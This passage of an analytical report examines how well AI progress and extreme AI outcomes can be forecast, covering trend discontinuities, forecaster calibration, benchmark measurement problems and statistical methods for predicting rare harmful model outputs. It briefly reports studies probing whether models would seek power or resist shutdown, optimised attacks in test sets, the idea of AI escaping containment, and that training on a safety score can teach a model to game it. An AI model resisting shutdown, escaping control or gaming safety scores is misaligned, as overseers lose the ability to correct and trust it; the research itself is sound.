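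An AI Impacts researcher checked this guess against the overlap between the two lists. AI Impacts had studied seven of the technologies that Sempere thought had made a big jump, and had confirmed the jump in three. Applying that fraction to all 12 gives about five in 50, so both approaches give roughly 10%. The check uses only seven cases, however, and Sempere's judgements came mostly from encyclopedia entries. He raised his estimate to 30% for AI, but said he had no principled way of doing so.

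### How the AI cases compare in size

Measured in years ahead of trend, the AI cases are much smaller than those from other technologies. The highest estimate for AlphaGo is 12 years, less than a tenth of the superconductor's 140, and most of the AI cases are between a few months and five years ahead. The AI trends that AI Impacts itself examined were also smooth. In the ratings of chess programs, one point in 2008 stands out at four years ahead of the trend. AlexNet, the neural network that won an image-recognition contest in 2012 and started the current boom, was only a few years ahead of a very short trend.

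But a year of progress is a much larger improvement in a fast-moving field. METR's time horizon doubled about every 196 days over the long run, so ten years of progress is nearly 19 doublings, or a factor of about 400,000. If a model was expected to manage five-hour tasks, AI Impacts would count it as even a moderate jump only if it managed tasks of two million hours, about a thousand years of one person's full-time work.

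GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as the previous record holder, and the *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. Yet GPT-3 was only eight months ahead of trend, while the ship was 400 years ahead, because the record for language models had grown elevenfold in the previous year and warships had been growing slowly for two centuries. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the computing power used in the largest training runs grew about tenfold a year. At that pace, a laboratory that spent a hundred times as much on computing as any other would be two years ahead.

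Parameters are an input, though, and GPT-3's performance improved less than its parameter count grew. Its perplexity on the Penn Treebank was a little over half of GPT-2's. No measure of AI performance has jumped as far in one step as explosive power per weight did in 1945, when it went from about twice that of TNT to about 4,500 times. Measured as multiples, AI's largest steps resemble the smaller ones among the ten.

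The absence of a century-sized jump in AI is weak evidence that one won't happen. AI Impacts found an average of 0.001 such jumps per trend per year. At that rate, following ten AI measures for five years each would give an expected 0.05 jumps and about a 95% chance of seeing none. Even if jumps were ten times as frequent in AI as in the technologies AI Impacts studied, which it chose because they looked likely to have jumps, the chance of seeing none would still be about 60%.

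### Remembered surprises and shared mistakes

Most of the AI cases are well known because they surprised people. If forecasters had given 200 milestones a 10% chance each and been perfectly calibrated, about twenty would have happened. An article about those twenty would make the forecasters look bad because it would leave out the 180 that didn't happen, which would have made no news.

Using lists of questions fixed before the answers were known avoids this problem. Hypermind's first round and the 2022 tournament together had eight AI questions. In five of them, the result fell in a range to which the forecasters (in the tournament, the superforecasters) had given a probability below 10%. Calibrated forecasters should expect about one such result. If the questions were independent, the chance of five or more would be about 1 in 2,300.

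The eight questions weren't independent, because MATH and MMLU appear in both contests and one wave of better language models was behind most of the answers. It would be fairer to treat them as one or two observations. Forecasters badly underestimated language models in 2021 and 2022, and the record contains no second wave on that scale for which forecasters gave probabilities. AI Digest's survey for 2025, which also fixed its questions in advance, came out roughly even on test scores.

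The same caution applies to agreement among methods. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND study that language models mostly drafted and people then checked and revised. It reports that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates for very capable AI, and it treats this agreement as strengthening the signal. But the forecasters read the same news and often one another's work, so one impressive AI model can move all three. The study also says that the field has too few settled forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

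### Benchmarks that change under the same name

Even an honest list of forecasts is no better than the measurements used to judge the forecasts. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, set out to forecast AI milestones from public data but ended up auditing whether the data could support a forecast. The audit covered 62 AI systems, with evidence up to 12 August 2026.

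An obvious forecast would relate the computing power used to train a model to the length of task it can do, known as its time horizon. Only seven of the 62 systems have public figures for both. Companies that keep their models private mostly don't disclose computing power, and 19 of the 27 closed systems lack an estimate, including all those in the sample released in 2026. The 35 systems with published weights all have an estimate, but METR had not measured the time horizon of any of them. Because the figures aren't missing at random, we can learn little about the other systems from a curve fitted to the seven.

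Of the 71 substantive measurements in the audit, 52 (73%) come from METR's time-horizon programme, and six appeared in peer-reviewed publications. Costa measures how concentrated the sources are by squaring each source's share, adding the squares and taking the reciprocal. Two sources of equal size would give a value of 2. His record has 16 sources but a value of 1.85. Any flaw in METR's tasks would affect most of the evidence.

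These percentages call for caution because Costa works alone, his paper is a preprint, and he chose many of the systems for the computing-power analysis, which drew him towards METR's data. He calls the record a sample, not a census. The companies also hold much denser records than the public does. Still, METR and Epoch AI supply the central measurements for most of the 2025 and 2026 cases in the table, so his point about dependence applies to those cases too.

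Costa also found that METR's January 2026 task set widens the differences between models, which makes trends look faster than they did on the old set. Seven systems have time horizons on both sets. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of those horizons and got a slope of 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. This means that if one model's horizon is twice another's on the old tasks, it is about 2.3 times as long on the new ones. Dividing the old set's doubling time since 2024, 109 days, by 1.21 gives 90 days, close to the 89 days METR published for the new set.

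The stretching is larger for some pairs of models. Epoch AI reported in 2025 that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times GPT-4's, that GPT-4's was 36 times GPT-3's, and that both gains fitted the long-run trend. On the new tasks, GPT-5's horizon is about 60 times GPT-4's. Over the 29 months between the two models, a 60-fold gain implies a doubling every 148 days, compared with every 189 days for a 25-fold gain.

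Analysts comparing percentage scores must also choose a scale. Costa compared six systems on MMLU and on its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. When scores are converted to the log-odds of a correct answer, the slope relating the two sets of scores is 0.98, and the tests look like shifted copies of each other. The slope is 1.31 on raw percentages and 1.98 on their logarithms. Six or seven systems are only enough to reliably detect distortions of about 25%. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems measured on both versions.

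### Which verdicts survive

The evidence still supports a speed-up in METR's time horizons around 2024, though its size is less certain. The speed-up doesn't depend on METR's change of tasks, because on the old set alone the horizon has doubled every 109 days since 2024, against every 196 days over the long run. Epoch AI's index, which uses many other tests, also rises faster from 2024, though the method may have produced that change. But on the old tasks GPT-5 falls about on the slower trend, and the fit since 2024 starts in the range where longer tasks are hardly harder. The best remaining evidence for the speed-up is the steady rate from o3 to Astra, although it compares models across two sets of tasks.

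AlphaFold 2 has the most trustworthy measurement of any case because it was tested in a long-running blind contest, though it is still unclear how many years of earlier progress its advance was worth. The evidence that forecasts in 2021 and 2022 were too low is also reliable, because forecasters had committed to probabilities on questions they did not choose afterwards. The same is true of the finding that no AI case has been worth a century of earlier progress, since even five times AlphaGo's highest estimate would be less than the figure for the superconductor, the smallest of the ten with a published size.

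The claim that AlphaGo stunned the experts holds up less well, because it depends on which experts one quotes. ARC-AGI-3 comes from a single maker, has only a few months of scores, and gives results that depend heavily on the harness used to run the model. Anthropic's faster pace is the most consequential entry in the table and the hardest to check, because outsiders can't see the newest models or most of METR's evidence.

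## What the record implies about extreme outcomes

Almost every case so far concerns what an AI system could do or how fast its abilities grew, and none is a catastrophe. To predict a catastrophe from a gain in capability, a forecaster must also predict at least three further events. Someone has to give a capable system access to resources such as money, computer networks or laboratories. The system or its user has to do serious harm with that access, by intention or by mistake. And the defences that normally contain such harm have to fail on a very large scale.

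Errors in these links multiply. Suppose that each of the four, counting the capability itself, has a 30% chance once the earlier ones have happened. The chance of the whole chain is then 0.3⁴, or 0.8%. If each has a 60% chance, the chain has a 13% chance. Two people who differ by a factor of two on every link therefore differ by a factor of sixteen on the outcome. The record of AI surprises bears mainly on the first link.

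In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep growing. They expect limits on deployment to prevent extreme outcomes, because organisations rarely hand important decisions to a system that has not done well on less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off long before anyone let it run a factory. They also want defences close to the target, such as email filters against fraud and checks on orders for dangerous materials against terrorism, which help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Their analysis leaves out military AI, a large omission for anyone interested in extreme outcomes.

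A forum post, *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, gives a reason to doubt that access will come so gradually. People who worried about AI used to argue whether a very capable system could escape from a sealed computer, but companies connected early, imperfect general-purpose models to the internet and sold them widely.

The post's author concludes more broadly that one can forecast a number well and still misjudge its effects on the world. During the Covid pandemic, the author overestimated how much worse countries without lockdowns would fare, because people chose to stay home once hospitals filled up. A commenter calls this error "sleepwalk bias", the assumption that people will not react to a danger they can see. Such reactions could also prevent an AI catastrophe, provided that the danger is visible early enough.

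### Extremes as foreseeable trends

On one reading of the record, extreme outcomes will follow trends that people can already extrapolate. This is close to Christiano's side of the 2021 debate, and several cases support it. GPT-3's loss matched OpenAI's curve. On Epoch AI's scale, a line through older models only slightly underestimated the best models a year later. Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low because she gave the recent trend little weight.

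A smooth trend can still have an abrupt effect. In August 1957 the Soviet Union successfully tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile, and the minimum time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to about 24 minutes. Grace argues that an observer could plausibly have predicted this jump. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight like a thrown ball, so its range fixes its speed. Ignoring air resistance and the Earth's curvature, a missile launched at the most efficient angle covers the ground at

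speed = √(*g* × range ÷ 2),

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. For the shortest Atlantic crossing, about 1,600 miles, this gives about 7,000 knots, which matches Grace's figure. A rocket with a quarter of that range moves half as fast, and 3,500 knots is still more than ten times the speed of an aircraft that takes 14 hours from Moscow to New York. Shorter-range rockets therefore already had most of the necessary speed and lacked only the distance. Anyone who extended the trend in rocket range to the width of the Atlantic could have estimated when the record for crossing it would jump by centuries' worth of progress.

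AI could produce the same effect if one ability has to reach a threshold before the others count. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (artificial general intelligence) discusses a version of this argument, in which a machine that replaces a person must be good enough at every part of the job, so by the time it can do the hardest part, it may be far better than people at the rest. For example, when driverless cars are safe enough for general use, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, and cycling would suddenly become safer.

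The AI Impacts researchers doubt that this causes many large jumps, because it should happen whenever one kind of machine replaces another, yet large jumps are rare. People can also usually adopt a new tool for part of a job first, which spreads the change out. Their argument is weaker for tasks where partial success is worth little. An attacker who completes 28 of the 32 steps in a network intrusion may gain almost nothing, while a slightly better system that completes all 32 achieves the whole goal.

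The missile example also shows a limit of the trend reading, because the width of the Atlantic was known, whereas no one has a comparable figure for the level of ability that would make an AI catastrophe possible. That level also changes as defenders improve. Companies' safety policies set thresholds in advance, such as a doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress, but people choose those numbers by judgement. A trend in one measure also doesn't show which other abilities will appear, as the researchers who tracked GPT-3's loss found.

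### Why a steady trend leaves the date uncertain

Suppose someone chooses a time horizon of 2,000 hours, about a year of one person's full-time work, as the level that matters. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in February 2026. Reaching 2,000 hours from there takes log₂(2,000 ÷ 12), or 7.4, doublings, which is 30 months at four months per doubling and 52 months at seven. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 and for the rough figure for GPT-6 Astra.

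| Starting point | Doublings to 2,000 hours | Date at 4 months each | Date at 7 months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours, February 2026 | 7.4 | summer 2028 | spring 2030 |
| 5 hours, February 2026 | 8.6 | end of 2028 | early 2031 |
| 66 hours, February 2026 | 4.9 | autumn 2027 | end of 2028 |
| 40 hours, September 2026 | 5.6 | summer 2028 | end of 2029 |

In the first row, a three-month error in the doubling time accumulates over 7.4 doublings into a gap of 22 months. The threshold is also uncertain. If the level that matters is 20,000 hours, the date is another 3.3 doublings later, which adds 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower one. Even if the trend holds perfectly, the date could still be uncertain by several years.

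In the last row, adding Astra narrows the gap between the two dates by leaving the fast-trend date unchanged and moving the slow-trend date about five months earlier. The dates converge as fewer doublings remain before the threshold, so the forecast becomes precise only when little time remains to use it. The calculation also assumes that a 2,000-hour horizon on METR's tasks would mean a year of real work, which Naam's comparison with work inside AI companies makes doubtful.

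### Extremes as black swans

In *AGI as a Black Swan Event*, McAleese (2022) considers whether the arrival of AGI could be a black swan, Taleb's term for a rare, extreme event that looks predictable only afterwards. He offers this as one model among several. If it applies, forecasts of when AGI will arrive may fail completely, analogies with past technologies will be misleading, and the most extreme effect may outweigh all the others combined. He recalls that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power the day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was fifty years away, and he and his brother achieved it two years later.

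Among the AI cases, GPT-3 best supports this reading, because no one is known to have forecast its new skills. A dangerous ability might appear with just as little notice.

A commenter objected to McAleese that people have predicted AGI "for ages, just not the exact shape or timing". This is a good objection, because an outcome that forecasters have given a probability is not outside regular expectations, and participants in the 2022 tournament were asked about human extinction by 2100. McAleese partly concedes the point by describing AGI as a known unknown and saying that black swans are usually unknown unknowns. The term "black swan" therefore fits the way an extreme outcome comes about better than the outcome itself.

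Taleb insists that whether a route is unforeseen depends on the observer. *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* says that, to its author's knowledge, no one had highlighted the gradual, commercial release of general-purpose models. A commenter replied that Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy had discussed the financial incentives for it in 2015. Another reader jokingly complained that a later version of the argument was in chapter 22 of a book.

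Taleb advises preparing for extreme outcomes instead of predicting them, and this appeals to people who disagree about how dangerous AI is. Narayanan and Kapoor, who think catastrophic misalignment is the most speculative of AI's risks, recommend building resilience through early-warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for whistleblowers and stronger general defences. They favour these measures because these would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. McAleese, who takes extinction seriously, doubts that resilience is enough for AGI. He would rather people imagined many scenarios, so that fewer possibilities remain unknown.

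The black-swan reading does not explain why so much of the record is regular. If unforeseeable outliers drove AI progress, a single trend line fitted to dozens of benchmarks should not have predicted the following year's scores so well. The reading is also hard to test, because its supporters can count every surprise as confirmation and every successful forecast as an ordinary event.

### Extremes as dragon kings

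Sornette's dragon king is an extreme event produced by a mechanism that the smaller events lack. In AI, the obvious candidate for such a mechanism is AI research done by AI. People who expect an *intelligence explosion* argue that the human brain, until now the main source of new ideas, has hardly improved, but AI systems could help to design better AI systems, which would then design better ones still. They seldom use Sornette's term, but their argument fits it, because this loop was barely running during the earlier advances.

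AI Impacts acknowledges that such a feedback loop could look much like a jump even if each step were only a little faster than the last. Its researchers were not persuaded that this would happen, because positive feedback is common and very rarely goes fast enough and far enough to dominate everything else. They said the argument could become strong if someone found a reason to expect an unusually persistent loop, or if quantitative models pointed to very fast growth. METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace has nearly doubled, mostly because of AI, is the best evidence in the record that a loop has begun, but it does not show that the loop will keep strengthening.

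A strengthening loop makes each doubling quicker than the one before. Suppose METR's horizon doubles in four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the previous one. The 7.4 doublings from 12 hours to 2,000 hours then take 22 months instead of 30. Even infinitely many doublings would take only 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1), so the curve becomes vertical on a definite date. In reality something must stop it earlier, but the calculation shows why a small, steady gain in speed can matter so much.

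The horizon data do not show this pattern. From Opus 4.6 to Astra, the horizon doubled about every 120 days, much as it had before. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the last, the average would have been about 88 days. But the data cannot rule the pattern out, since Astra's horizon would have fit it if it had been only a little over 60 hours instead of about 40.

A steepening curve can also give a false warning. The hyperbola that fits British warship sizes reaches infinity in the late 1860s. About a decade earlier, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel launched the *Great Eastern*. Growth then apparently stopped, and by many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Grace wonders whether shipbuilders had followed the trend into a new constraint. Someone watching AI for signs of a runaway loop faces the same difficulty, because a loop that is about to run away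 looks the same beforehand as one that is about to hit a limit.

AlphaFold 2 is the AI case most like Sornette's example of Paris, and the first AlphaFold's win two years earlier was a warning sign. More computing power, more money and gradual improvements in training explain most of the other cases well enough without a separate mechanism.

### The chance that the next jump is the largest

The number of past capability jumps alone gives a rough estimate of how likely the next one is to be the largest so far. The estimate assumes that past jumps are *exchangeable* with the next one, meaning that any ordering of their sizes is equally likely. After *n* jumps, the probability that the next is the largest is then 1 ÷ (*n* + 1). After eight jumps, this is one in nine, or about 11%.

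The formula holds whatever the shape of the distribution, but how much larger a new record would be depends heavily on the tail. If the sizes follow a power law with exponent μ, the chance that the next jump is at least ten times the largest of the eight is 10^(−μ) ÷ 9. If they follow an exponential distribution, which has a much thinner tail, the chance is 8! × 10! ÷ 18!, or about 1 in 44,000.

| Distribution of jump sizes | Next jump is the largest | Next jump is at least ten times the largest |
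|---|---|---|
| Power law, μ = 2/3 (as for earthquakes) | 11% | 2.4% |
| Power law, μ = 2 | 11% | 0.1% |
| Exponential | 11% | 0.002% |

The top and bottom rows differ by a factor of about a thousand, and no one knows which row describes AI.

The next jump may not be exchangeable with the eight recorded ones, which could raise or lower its chance of setting a record. The eight cases are famous because they were surprising, so they are probably larger than typical jumps, and an ordinary new jump is less likely to beat them. But companies now spend far more on AI than in 2015, and the trends that Grace studied often sped up after a jump. If these changes make the next jump as large as the largest of three jumps drawn from the old distribution, its chance of setting a record rises to 3 ÷ 11, or 27%. The cases are also not independent, and a frightening jump may lead people to slow down development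 and so make the next jump smaller.

Eight cases are too few to determine how heavy the tail is. Statisticians describe its shape with a number ξ, which is 0 for an exponential tail and 1/μ for a power law, so the table's three distributions have ξ values of 1.5, 0.5 and 0. With *n* observations from the tail, the usual estimate of ξ has a standard error of about (1 + ξ) ÷ √*n*. For eight observations and an estimate of 0.5, the 95% interval runs from about −0.5 to 1.5, which includes all three values. This interval is optimistic, because the formula is accurate only for large samples.

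*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that tail estimates can easily be wrong even with far more data. Zhou scored the toxicity of language models' replies and compared the tails of the scores. Reliably detecting a difference of 0.1 in ξ takes about 1,570 tail observations per model. In a pilot with 100 per model, adding noise to a model's input seemed to raise ξ by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. When Zhou repeated the experiment with fifteen times as many prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009.

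His data also seemed at first to have very heavy tails, with ξ around 1, because the scoring program's scores cannot exceed 1 and the worst replies clustered just below that limit. After he converted the scores to a scale without a ceiling, ξ came out at about 0 or slightly below. Benchmark percentages also have a ceiling, so anyone who estimates a tail from them risks the same mistake.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from common behaviour

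Researchers can get much larger samples for the narrower question of how often a finished model will misbehave. A company may test a model on a few thousand prompts before the model answers billions a day, so a failure too rare to appear in testing can still happen often in use. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) used extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to predict such failures.

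For each test prompt, Jones and colleagues measured *p*, the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer, even if it refused when they tried it. They converted *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and took the ten highest scores. Extreme value theory suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fitted that line and extended it to the number of prompts expected after release.

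In effect, −ln *p*, where *p* is the riskiest prompt's chance of producing the harmful answer, shrinks by a constant factor with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of producing that answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-a-thousand chance. Then −ln *p* has halved, from 13.8 to 6.9. If it keeps halving, the riskiest of 10,000 prompts has a 3% chance and the riskiest of 100,000 has an 18% chance. The forecast would show a substantial risk even though the tests contained no failures.

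They tested the method on prompts that asked for instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast the riskiest of 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The method also worked on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist a shutdown, though a model's answers may not match what it does in practice.

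Jones and colleagues never extrapolated beyond a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, because checking a larger forecast would have cost too much. Forecasting from thousands of prompts to billions would mean extrapolating over a millionfold increase. They also drew the test prompts and the later prompts from the same source, whereas real users change their behaviour and attackers adapt.

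Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) later found a serious weakness in the method. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, they applied it to real users' prompts labeled "toxic" and forecast the chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst of 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

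Their analysis splits the forecast's error into parts. Random noise tends to make the forecast slightly too high. If the tail curves instead of following a straight line, the forecast may err either way. The most dangerous error comes from a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one of their experiments, specially optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts. A test set of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a set of 891 has a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the test set contains none, the forecast can fit its prompts well and still be wrong about the full population. As Schwarzer and Niekum point out, no forecasting method can fix this if the common prompts carry little information about the rare ones.

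Researchers have proposed training a model so that its worst failures follow the trend predicted by its common behaviour. This cut the squared error of the forecast by factors of 14 to 60 in their two main experiments, a game in which a model must keep a password secret and a simple grid world with traps. They tested only small models, of up to 8 billion parameters. Training on a safety score can also teach a model to improve the score without becoming safer.

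Other researchers estimate how often rare failures occur by deliberately producing them and then correcting for the oversampling. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes a method that steers a model to create an unsafe version, samples from it, and calculates how often the original would have given the same answers. The method can estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would need 10,000 to see one case on average. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents another method, tested on twelve models, for estimating how often a model uses extreme amounts of computing resources.

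These methods can estimate how often a given model does a given harmful thing, which is one step towards an extreme outcome. Someone must first name the behaviour to measure, so the forecasts can't cover an ability that no one has imagined.

### What narrow intervals do to small probabilities

Without such measurements, the probability of an extreme outcome is a matter of judgement, and people often give ranges that are too narrow, as Carlini's readers did. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve, but her 90% intervals contain the answer only half the time. Her curve is then too narrow by a factor of 2.4, and the table compares her stated probabilities for outcomes at one end of the scale with the actual ones.

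| Stated probability | Actual probability |
|---|---|
| 5% | 25% |
| 1% | 17% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 2.6% |

The correction grows rapidly as the stated probability shrinks, from a factor of five for a claim of 5% to a factor of about 26,000 for a claim of one in a million. Very small probabilities from a forecaster with this record therefore carry almost no information beyond "unlikely".

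If a forecaster's range of dates for a milestone is too narrow, she should give more probability both to reaching it next year and to not reaching it for decades. A range that is too narrow is a reason to take early dates more seriously, but it does not show that they are likely.

A catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so a forecaster can't allow for error by widening a range. For such events, the chance that her whole model is wrong matters most. Suppose her model gives catastrophe a 1 in 10,000 chance. If there is a 5% chance that the model is badly wrong, and a 2% chance of catastrophe in that case, the total chance is about 0.11%, eleven times the model's figure. The AI Futures Project's model seems to have failed within three months, so a 5% allowance for failure is not excessive.

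The 2% is harder to justify. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a sound probability needs either a set of similar past events, as in car insurance, or a precise model, as in poker. AI catastrophe has neither, and published estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. They contrast these estimates with the one for the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Further measurements of its orbit soon settled the question, and Narayanan and Kapoor think that research could similarly show whether the risk of catastrophic misalignment is zero. Until it does, a forecaster's total probability of catastrophe depends mostly on how often models like hers fail and how likely a catastrophe is when they do. The record of AI surprises gives a rough idea of how often they fail, but it contains no catastrophe from which to estimate the second probability.
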